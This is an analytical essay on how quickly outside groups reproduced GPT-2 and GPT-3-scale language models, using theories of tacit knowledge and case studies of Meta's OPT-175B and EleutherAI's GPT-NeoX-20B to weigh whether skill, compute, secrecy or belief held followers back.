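# How quickly outsiders reproduced frontier language models, and what this shows about unwritten training know-how

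## What tacit know-how is and what a replication lag can show

Tacit know-how is skill that people have but have not written down, and that others pick up by practice or from someone who already has it. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes some of this skill, and people in AI have disagreed for years about how much. If it takes a great deal, the laboratory that first builds a new kind of model (the originating laboratory) has a lead that rivals cannot close just by spending money or reading papers. If it takes little, anyone with enough computers and a good paper can follow. The usual evidence is the replication lag, the time from the first public showing of a capability to its reproduction by others. The lag is fairly easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a group can be late for many reasons unrelated to skill.

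### How a large language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, engineers run a very large body of text through the program in batches. The program predicts the next token at every position, and a formula combines the prediction errors into a single number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts it slightly that way. The size of the shift depends on a setting called the learning rate. A large run repeats this step tens or hundreds of thousands of times.

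A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Engineers address this in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, come mostly from heavy use of reinforcement learning.

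Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives the figure for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

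Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip in the years after GPT-3, performs at most 312 trillion of these operations a second, so a single A100 would need 32 years to train GPT-3 even at full speed. The model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes each, its parameters fill 350 gigabytes, while the larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes, and training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone. Engineers therefore divide the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among several chips, put different layers on different chips, and run copies of the whole arrangement side by side on different text. The chips spend part of their time waiting for one another, so a run achieves only a share of their theoretical speed, called its hardware utilisation. With 1,000 A100s, GPT-3's computation takes about 29 days at 40% utilisation and 58 days at 20%. A team that splits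 the model badly needs more chip time, so skill and computing power can partly substitute for each other.

Runs also go wrong. The loss should fall more or less smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. Engineers call this a loss spike, or a divergence if the run does not recover by itself. They save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. To fix a spike, they typically return to a checkpoint from before it, lower the learning rate or skip the text that came just before the spike, and restart. Somebody has to judge which of these to try, and how long to wait first, while thousands of dollars of chip time go by. Small trial runs are limited preparation because some problems appear only at full size, and few people have sat through a full-size run. If tacit know-how is a barrier anywhere in model training, it should be one in handling these failures.

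### Tacit, codified and withheld knowledge

Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code, logs or guides so that outsiders can use it. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3's number of layers and learning rate in its paper. Withheld knowledge is also written down, but the laboratory keeps it private, as OpenAI did with its training code for GPT-3. Tacit knowledge is unwritten, such as an engineer's sense of whether a wobble in the loss will pass by itself.

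The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example comes from his earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he says he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. Polanyi's point is about individuals, and a skill that is hard to explain can still be widely learned, as cycling is. Tacit know-how holds back a rival organisation only if it also spreads slowly between groups, and whether it does depends on the case.

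Two studies by sociologists of science looked at such cases. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a group whose laser worked, and people who had all the particulars but had never built one could not pass the skill on. Sometimes the teachers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory found it impossible to machine its electrodes to the mathematical profile it had received, while an American one used lengths of aluminium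 banister rail and succeeded completely. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. If written designs were enough, copying a bomb should be much easier than inventing one. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project. The British, some of whom had worked at Los Alamos, needed five. Collins's evidence is stronger here because he could trace the skill moving with people and because the equipment was too cheap to be the obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, but they concede that the length of a programme is a "less than conclusive"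 sign of difficulty, since the programmes abroad also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium and differed in urgency and resources.

Both cases involve some plain secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), lists such "concealed knowledge" among five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact. The other four remain even when nobody is hiding anything. Host and visitor may attend to different details, so the visitor never asks the right question. The host can convey some things only by pointing at them or letting the visitor feel them. Some habits are essential though neither side has noticed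 them, and people exercise some abilities, such as forming a grammatical sentence, without knowing how.

When assessing whether rivals can catch up, it is better to separate concealment from other kinds of tacit know-how, because a single leak or detailed paper can suddenly end it. Outsiders find the two hard to distinguish. A team whose model keeps diverging during training may lack a sentence from another company's internal notes or a year of practice, and an engineer hired from that company brings both.

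Tacit know-how also has a shelf life. As Collins describes, procedures become routine when scientists come to understand what they were doing, when enough people have learned the skill, or when someone packages it into equipment that works at the turn of a key. Free software that splits a model over many chips is packaging of this kind. How much skill it replaces is an open question, and the weapons history gives some reason for caution. According to MacKenzie, Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras abroad, yet a programme that began in the mid-1970s had produced no bomb by 1991, partly for want of skilled people. (Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, so even this is not a clean test.)

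### What a lag is made of

The followers of a new model may attempt a replication, which rebuilds the particular model as closely as public information allows, or an emulation, which reaches the same level with a design of their own. In both cases the lag is a sum of several stretches of time:

- the time before anyone decides to try
- the time to obtain computers and data
- the time to learn how to do it
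- the time to train the model
- the time until the group publishes

Only the time spent learning is evidence about tacit know-how. Training GPT-3 again would take a month or two on the hardware assumed above, so if a follower's model appears two years later, nearly all of the delay came from something other than the training run, and we need to work out what.

France's first atomic bomb shows how misleading the total lag can be. France tested it in February 1960, more than fourteen years after the first American test. But MacKenzie recounts that many in France had thought only a superpower could build such a weapon, until the British test of 1952 undermined that belief, and that the government committed itself only in 1954. Well over half of the lag had passed by then. The remainder includes the time spent producing plutonium, and nobody can say how long the design work would have taken if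 the plutonium had already been available.

The sapphire study shows the learning as it happened. A Moscow group had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time once struck, and no Western laboratory had come within a factor of eight of its figures. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they had a measurement of the right order of magnitude. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. After two decades of delay, the two groups had needed three weeks of work side by side, spread over a year. Collins attributes "at least some" of the twenty years to missing tacit knowledge. Western scientists also doubted the result, suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and had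 few ties with Soviet science.

The length of a lag also depends on the starting date chosen. The Canadians first operated a TEA laser in early 1968, but the work stayed classified for two years, so a lag measured from the first working device is two years longer than one measured from the announcement. The stretches of a lag can also overlap, since a team may practise on small models while it waits for chips, and may learn from a failed run that also uses up computer time.

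### What to expect if skill, computers or secrets are the barrier

If tacit skill is what holds outsiders back, groups with money and chips should fail, or succeed only after long practice, even with a good published description. Their troubles should be ones that experience cures, such as training runs that diverge and poor use of the chips. Hiring people who have trained such models before should shorten the lag, and a group's later models should come faster than its first.

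If lack of compute is the barrier, the replication lag should rise and fall with the price of training compute. Rich companies should reproduce a model early and with little difficulty, and poorer groups should follow as chips become cheaper or someone lends them a cluster. A group that fails for lack of chips should succeed with the same people soon after it gets them.

If the barrier is withheld knowledge, even experienced, well-funded teams should be stuck or have to work out their own method until the training recipe is published. After that, outsiders should reproduce the result within weeks or months.

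A fourth possibility is that nobody capable wanted to do it or believed it would work. In that case, a convincing demonstration should set off several attempts at once, even if it reveals nothing about the method.

These predictions overlap. Hiring insiders should help under the secrecy explanation too, because they know what the unpublished documents contain. A better test is whether experienced people still have an advantage once the recipe is public. A quick replication after publication is also ambiguous if the paper was the first proof that the result was possible, since that proof may have helped as well as the recipe. The effect of the recipe is easier to isolate when the demonstration comes first, as it did with reasoning models. OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, and DeepSeek described a method in January 2025.

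*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of many models by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes 14 to 18% of the differences in performance between models to the company that made them, and concludes that growth in compute outweighs everything else. This counts against a large role for company-specific skill, though less than it may seem. The company effect combines engineering ability with things companies withhold, such as private datasets. It also leaves out any skill that all the companies in the comparison share, which may be what a newcomer lacks.

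Case histories have their own biases, which run in different directions. Failures tend to go unreported, which makes the task look easier than it is. Collins learned only by asking around that a British group had built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, failed to get it to work, and given up. Some capable groups never try because they have other priorities, which makes a capability look harder to reproduce than it is.

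The apparent lag also depends on what counts as success. A TEA laser either fires or does not, but a language model can match GPT-3 in training compute and still do worse on tests, or match it on some tests but not others. A developer who knows in advance which tests people will look at can also prepare for them. A lenient test can shorten the apparent lag by months without any change in what the builders know how to do.

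## The first models to match GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

Outsiders had copied one OpenAI model before GPT-3 appeared. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and published a paper, some of the code and a much smaller version. It held back the full-size model, partly because staff feared that people would use it to produce fake news. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis by Shevlane that draws on interviews with the people involved, describes three efforts that followed. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that writes news articles, between April and late May, and put their training code online. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full-size GPT-2. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own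 copy for anyone to download. That was six months after OpenAI's announcement and nearly three months before OpenAI released the original.

None of the three students had much relevant experience. Leahy had never used Google's TPU chips or a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. Writing as ConnorJL in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the work took him about 200 hours. Many of his problems came from the chips. One function described in Google's manual did not exist, and he solved several other undocumented problems by trial and error. OpenAI's paper also left out details such as how the learning rate changed during training, so he guessed. His copy was much weaker than the original. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*,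 avoided many of these problems by reusing Grover's code and settings, and their copy mostly scored between OpenAI's largest and second-largest versions at predicting text.

All three students relied on free computers from Google, which wanted to show off its chips. Leahy estimated that his share was worth about $43,000. He had given up before Google offered him a bigger machine. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, but most of it was wasted because the first of the ten models they trained was the best. They estimated that a single run cost about $50,000. Nvidia published Megatron, its code for training such models on its own chips, in the same month as their release. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a high-school student could do it with the Megatron code and enough money.

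GPT-3 was harder to reproduce than GPT-2, whose parameters take up 3 gigabytes and fit on a single chip. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### Cottier's survey

The most detailed history of the attempts to match GPT-3 is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts that Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and published from December 2022 to January 2023. He spent about 500 hours on the research, which included case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, based mostly on public sources. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience of developing large language models, and surveyed every similar model he could find up to September 2022.

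Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense language model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and its training compute was comparable to GPT-3's or greater. In practice he set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Parameter count alone would have been misleading. PanGu-alpha, which Huawei and several Chinese partners built in 2020, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, using 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's total, and Cottier is 90% confident that it is clearly worse than GPT-3.

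Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original, was trained from scratch, and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. He gives most of his estimates with a 90% confidence interval, a range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. These ranges are often based on his own judgement rather than a statistical sample, and he warns that many span a factor of ten.

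### Who matched GPT-3, and when

The table lists the main models in the order their developers finished training them, with months counted from May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Months after GPT-3 | Made public | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 (developer's own date) | 7 | December 2021 | Emulation |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | By May 2021 (date of announcement) | 12 | May 2021 | Emulation |
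| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 (estimate) | About 12 | August 2021 | Emulation |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 (estimate) | 14 | 2021 | Emulation |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 (estimate) | 14 | October 2021 | Emulation |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 (estimate) | 16 | December 2021 | Emulation |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 (estimate) | 18 | April 2022 | Emulation |
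| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | May 2022 | Replication |

Two groups said they were trying to copy GPT-3 itself. Meta succeeded by Cottier's count, though he later doubted this. The volunteer group EleutherAI produced GPT-NeoX-20B, which is much smaller than GPT-3. Everyone else built a model of their own design at a similar or larger scale than GPT-3.

The evidence that these models matched GPT-3 is uneven. DeepMind tested Gopher against GPT-3 and other models on a wide range of tasks, and Cottier considers Gopher, Megatron-Turing and PaLM better than GPT-3. For Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which work in Chinese, he inferred similar ability from the amount of compute used to train them. He found little about the largest HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, beyond a press release, and gives only even odds that it is as good as GPT-3. The dates for these three models are therefore better evidence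 of when a company could carry out a training run of roughly this size than of when it matched GPT-3's abilities.

DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, so measuring by publication dates would put Gopher's lag at 19 months instead of seven. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could also have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, which would add four months to every lag in the table.

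### Attention at DeepMind and Google

Google had more money and computers than almost anyone in the table, yet took about 18 months to match GPT-3. Cottier thinks this is because neither Google nor DeepMind had fully grasped before GPT-3 how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Both already had the engineers, data and chips. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer who had worked with language models, told him that laboratories like Google had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that she was unsure it would have been a priority. By September 2021 Google had also trained a model with 137 billion parameters, and its later model PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3.

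This reading is plausible, and the speed of the catch-up supports it. If Google had lacked the skill, we would expect its first attempt at GPT-3's scale to have run into trouble. But the direct testimony comes from one former employee, and failed runs inside a company rarely become public.

DeepMind's quick success is harder to interpret. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an organisational push. Irving had come from OpenAI and may have brought know-how, a conviction that large models were worth building, or both. Either would help explain why DeepMind was first. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the GPT-3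 paper from that of insider knowledge, or of the excitement that followed when people began posting GPT-3's output on Twitter.

The wider pattern also fits an explanation based on belief. Several companies on three continents produced models of this size within about a year and a half of GPT-3's demonstration, and most did not try to copy it closely. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the followers, ahead of donated computers and free software.

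### How much skill it took

Cottier estimates that the core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with a billion parameters or more, including expertise in efficiency and debugging at that scale. Four people with six months each would have enough. That isn't a lot, but models of this size were still new when GPT-3 appeared, only 15 months after GPT-2.

Much of the work was on infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run over many chips and keeps it going. Cottier estimates from contributor lists in published papers that about 40% of a team worked on it, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 60%. He counts about 25 people in OpenAI's core team and 11 in Meta's.

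Cottier also built a simple model of how far skill can replace compute. In slightly rearranged form it is:

total compute cost = C × K × D ÷ U

C is what GPT-3's arithmetic would cost on rented A100 chips at full speed and list price. This is roughly $0.8 million at Google's 2022 price of about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations. K is the team's total compute, including trials and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run. D is the share of the list price the team pays. This share is lower if the team owns its chips. U is hardware utilisation.

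A leading laboratory might spend as much on trials as on the final run (K = 2), pay 30% of the list price because it owns its cluster, and reach 50% utilisation, for a bill of about $1 million. A less experienced team might use five times the final run's compute in total, pay 63% of the list price on a one-year rental, and reach 30% utilisation, for a bill of nearly $9 million. Cottier's round figures are $2 million (interval $0.5 million to $5 million) for a team that only the top three to seven laboratories could field, and $10 million ($3 million to $30 million) for about four people with two years of collective full-time experience.

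In the worked example, the second bill is about nine times the first. Roughly a factor of two arises because the first group owns its chips instead of renting them, which is a matter of wealth. The remaining factor of about four arises because the first group runs fewer trials and uses its chips more efficiently, where skill matters. On these numbers, inexperience roughly quadruples the cost of training a GPT-3, which would rule out a poor group but not a rich one.

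However, Cottier chose values of K, D and U to fit each budget, so the model shows combinations that would suffice and does not measure how much experience helps. He is 70% confident in its implications and notes that utilisation does not rise in step with a team's experience. The formula also leaves out time and the possibility that a team is too inexperienced to succeed, however many runs it can afford.

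### Why compute ranks ahead of expertise

Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise, partly because compute cost more than salaries or data collection. He estimates that salaries for an average project cost $1.7 million and total compute cost 16 times as much, with an interval of three to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's dataset would have cost about $660,000, or 1/31 of the compute cost. He is also 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model of this kind came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

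Both arguments are weaker than they look. Salaries measure what skilled engineers cost once a group has them, but are a poor measure of how long it takes to find or train them. Cottier notes that his figure leaves out the cost of hiring people who are good enough. The companies with capital also already employed experienced engineers, so the 85% claim is about as consistent with a shortage of skill as with a shortage of chips. And part of the compute bill pays for learning how to train the model. Cottier assumes that a typical project uses about three times the compute of its final run, and a team that knew exactly what to do would need much less.

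Sponsorship is better evidence, because it changes the supply of computers while the people stay the same. Leahy was stuck until Google offered him a larger machine, and then he trained his model. EleutherAI's main engineer told Cottier that compute held his group back more than talent did. These are the participants' own accounts, and people may prefer to blame their equipment, but Leahy's progress followed directly from the change in hardware.

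Costs also fell sharply between GPT-3 and its replication:

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from new chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work at a similar rental price. Utilisation also seems to have improved, from a reported 21% for GPT-3 to 47% for OPT-175B, though developers may measure it differently. So by 2022 a newcomer could have wasted several times as much computation as OpenAI and still paid no more.

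### Shared training software

OpenAI kept its GPT-3 training code private, but other companies provided code for training large models. Nvidia continued developing Megatron into a library called Megatron-LM, and in April 2021 its researchers and their collaborators described how to combine the different ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. Microsoft offered DeepSpeed, a library that makes training on many chips more efficient and is often used alongside Megatron-LM.

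The developers of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM used both Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Even Meta, which had plenty of engineers, chose to build on Megatron-LM for OPT-175B. In Collins's terms, the libraries packaged the skill of splitting a model across chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to give Megatron-LM away, since it sells the chips.

Cottier estimates that if usable code had been available from the start, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner (interval one to six months) and Meta about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Publishing the model's settings helped less. He estimates that a full list saves a follower 8% of the total compute (1 to 20%). These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but the difference between the two groups makes sense, because experienced engineers can write the code themselves instead of waiting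 for someone to release it.

The libraries still took some skill to use. EleutherAI's main engineer found them frustrating and slow to adapt, though he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM very fast. Engineers also can't learn from such code what to do when the loss jumps in the middle of a run, as it did repeatedly for Meta. Cottier applies Gokaslan's GPT-2 remark about the high-school student to GPT-3 as well. That seems too strong for a model whose training people still had to monitor, though he is probably right that the software made it much easier to start.

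### Where OPT-175B's 23 months went

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, presented Meta's model as "comparable to GPT-3" about 23 months after OpenAI had published the original. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the finished model, 33 of them for the training run. Meta finished training in January 2022 and published in May. The lag therefore divides roughly as follows:

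- 16 months before the project began
- six and a half weeks of preparation
- just under five weeks of training
- four months of evaluation, writing and release

The project took about a ninth of the total time. Any learning during it had to happen in the training run or in the weeks of preparation, which were also spent on data, code and trial runs. If Meta had begun the same project in June 2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have had a model by the end of that summer.

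Meta could not have worked quite as fast in June 2020, when the A100 was new and Nvidia had not yet explained how to train on thousands of chips. Some of the 16 months therefore passed while other people made the job cheaper and easier, and some passed because Meta had not decided to do it. The dates do not show how much of the time was due to each cause.

Meta also had earlier experience to draw on. According to Shevlane, researchers at Facebook, as the company was then called, and Harvard had already trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters by June 2019. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019, and AI21 Labs had built one like GPT-2 that same year. By early 2020, Google had trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion. The companies behind half the models in the timeline had therefore practised on smaller ones before GPT-3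 came out, and measuring their progress from May 2020 leaves out that practice.

At Meta, about two and a half years passed between the 1.4-billion-parameter model and the end of OPT-175B's training. This greatly overestimates the learning time, since nobody was working towards a model like GPT-3 for most of that period. The 78 days underestimate it, because they cover only what an experienced company still had to learn.

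## EleutherAI: volunteers with donated computers

EleutherAI started as a conversation on Discord, an online chat service. In July 2020, about six weeks after OpenAI published GPT-3, a handful of enthusiasts decided to copy it. One of them was Connor Leahy, the student who had copied GPT-2 a year earlier. Members later wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that their initial goal was a replication the public could use. They worked in their spare time and without funding. By January 2022 they had trained GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. They never trained a model of GPT-3's size. People who know the project disagree about whether they couldn't or didn't want to, and what the case shows about unwritten know-how depends on who is right.

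### Data, practice models and a shortage of chips

Google lent the group its first computers. Leahy still had free access to TPU chips through the programme that had supported his GPT-2 copy. Using them for models this large required Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure Google software library. EleutherAI (2021), a retrospective on the group's first year, describes progress as "hard won", and members blamed Google's documentation for much of the trouble.

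The members also needed training text. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's dataset private and described it only in outline, so they assembled their own dataset of over 800 gigabytes, called the Pile, and published it on 1 January 2021. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the group's largest model, lists 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Much of the work was tedious. Laurence Golding, a web developer who found the group through a Reddit post, spent his first month scraping and processing data. OpenAI's secrecy therefore added months of work but didn't stop the group. Richer followers then used the Pile. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1 on it, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

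The day after publishing the Pile, the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would provide enough Nvidia chips to train "a GPT-3-scale language model". Neither side paid the other, but the members promised to thank CoreWeave publicly, make a smaller version of the model that would be cheaper to run, and publish the parameters for free. Cottier reports that CoreWeave wanted to test its new machines and learn what customers would need for this kind of training.

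While they waited for those machines, the members practised on Google's TPUs. They trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They regarded these as "learning experiences" and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. By then their code for CoreWeave's chips, which built on Nvidia's and Microsoft's free libraries, was mostly stable, but a worldwide shortage had delayed the chips. In the meantime Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used the spare TPUs to train GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters. They released it in June, a little over a year after GPT-3.

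### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster of 96 A100 chips was ready in the second half of 2021, but its first results were poor. The members had never used InfiniBand, the type of fast network that connected the chips, and needed two weeks of trial and error to get the system working well. The training run began in early November, took 1,830 hours (76 days) and ended on 25 January 2022. The group released the model on 9 February.

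Engineers normally choose the settings for a run by trying many combinations, but the group lacked the resources to do that at this size. Black and colleagues started from the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3. OpenAI had not trained a 20-billion-parameter model, so the group picked a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They copied the number of tokens per step from the larger model and took another setting from their own small experiments. Their architecture, data and way of cutting text into tokens all differed from OpenAI's, and they concede that the settings were almost certainly no longer optimal, "and potentially never were".

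Even their published recipe gives the learning rate inconsistently, as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ in the text of the paper and 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the appendix's full list of settings. The appendix must be right, because the rate there falls by a factor of ten during training and ends at 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. A newcomer who copied the number from the text would train with a rate ten times too low. Because the group published its complete settings and code, a careful reader can catch such errors.

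Several things went wrong during the run. The members had meant two parts of each layer to share a step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, but a coding mistake gave each part its own. They noticed too late to restart, though small experiments afterwards suggested that the mistake made no difference. They also wanted to keep every checkpoint but had not set aside enough storage, so somebody had to move old checkpoints by hand. EleutherAI recounts in its second retrospective that people forgot more than once and the run crashed. A checklist would have prevented these crashes. Neither the paper nor the retrospective describes a divergence, the kind of failure that takes experience to deal with.

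The members had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, which is about as many as GPT-3 was trained on. They continued because the loss was still falling. The published settings imply that the model was trained on about 472 billion tokens, although the retrospective gives 400 billion. Using the higher figure, the rule of thumb gives a training compute of 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Cottier's estimate is 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.3 times GPT-3's compute. (His post says "roughly 3x", evidently a mistake.) The run falls just short of his threshold for a GPT-3-like model on either estimate.

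Each chip performed 117 trillion operations a second, or 37.5% of its theoretical maximum, which is between the figures reported for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. That percentage probably includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory, since the 5.7 × 10²² operations the model needed are about 29% of what the chips could have done in that time. Either percentage is respectable for engineers working part-time on unfamiliar machines.

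The scores below, from tests by Black and colleagues, are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly without seeing worked examples. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the GPT-3 versions it offered, so the group inferred them.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3, about 6.7 billion | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
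| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

On these tests GPT-J scored within three points of OpenAI's model of nearly the same size, and GPT-NeoX fell between the two versions of GPT-3, as its size would suggest. GPT-NeoX seems to have been worse than the full GPT-3 mainly because it was smaller, not because the volunteers trained it badly. The arithmetic results were less consistent. GPT-NeoX beat the full GPT-3 at subtracting two-digit numbers (68% against 58%) but did much worse at adding three-digit numbers (10% against 34%).

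Measuring a model properly also took skill. On one multiple-choice exam, members found that grading the model on the text of the answer instead of its letter raised scores about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Their first announcement understated GPT-NeoX's performance because a bug in the code that joined the pieces of the model had damaged the copy they tested.

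### How the members learned

The group did most of its learning before the big run. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Cottier that the group had already trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. "We largely knew what we were doing," she said, and the tests before the run mainly checked that the code was efficient.

The hours the group reported fit her account. Scaling, testing and evaluation took the equivalent of 920 hours on the cluster, on top of the 1,830 for training. Preliminary work was therefore at most about a third of the total, and somewhat less if much of the evaluation came after training. Total compute was about 1.5 times that of the final run, a lower ratio than Cottier assumed for a leading laboratory. But a team can get a low ratio by skipping tests it lacks the resources to run. Biderman said they tested less than they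 should have, took their best guess and "probably got a bit lucky". The ratio also leaves out the practice models, which ran on Google's chips.

The decision to continue past 300 billion tokens was also lucky. Two months after the run ended, DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and GPT-NeoX was already near the ratio of text to model size that DeepMind recommended.

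Biderman said EleutherAI's members also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere "to learn as much as possible". Collins found that the laser builders also consulted people who knew more. EleutherAI's access to these researchers makes it weaker evidence that papers and free code are enough to reproduce a model. What the researchers shared is unknown. It may have been tacit know-how, withheld knowledge or little more than encouragement.

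The paper mentions a few such contacts. AI21's researchers privately confirmed what data they had used, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on a draft. His comments came too late to affect the training, but they show that an amateur group could reach people at the top of the field. These laboratories might have shared less with a group they saw as a competitor.

Many members had no traditional credentials when they joined, yet by mid-2022 OpenAI had hired both Wang and Leo Gao, who had worked on the Pile and GPT-NeoX. EleutherAI had trouble keeping people because, according to its second retrospective, it was teaching them "skills that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and asking them to work for free. The know-how was evidently scarce enough to command a high salary, but people could learn much of it in a year or two outside a large laboratory if they had computers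 to practise on.

Black and colleagues go further, arguing that the most important thing for a follower to know is that scaling up language models works at all. They call the implementation "very fungible", since so many groups had managed it within two years. They were defending their decision to release the model, and this argument helped their case because it implies that their code and parameters would give leading laboratories little they did not already have.

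### Why the group stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX-20B as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3 because the model is much smaller and performs significantly worse. That describes the result fairly but doesn't explain why the group fell short. A former participant replied that the group could have scaled to 175 billion parameters, but that many members did not want to speed up the field.

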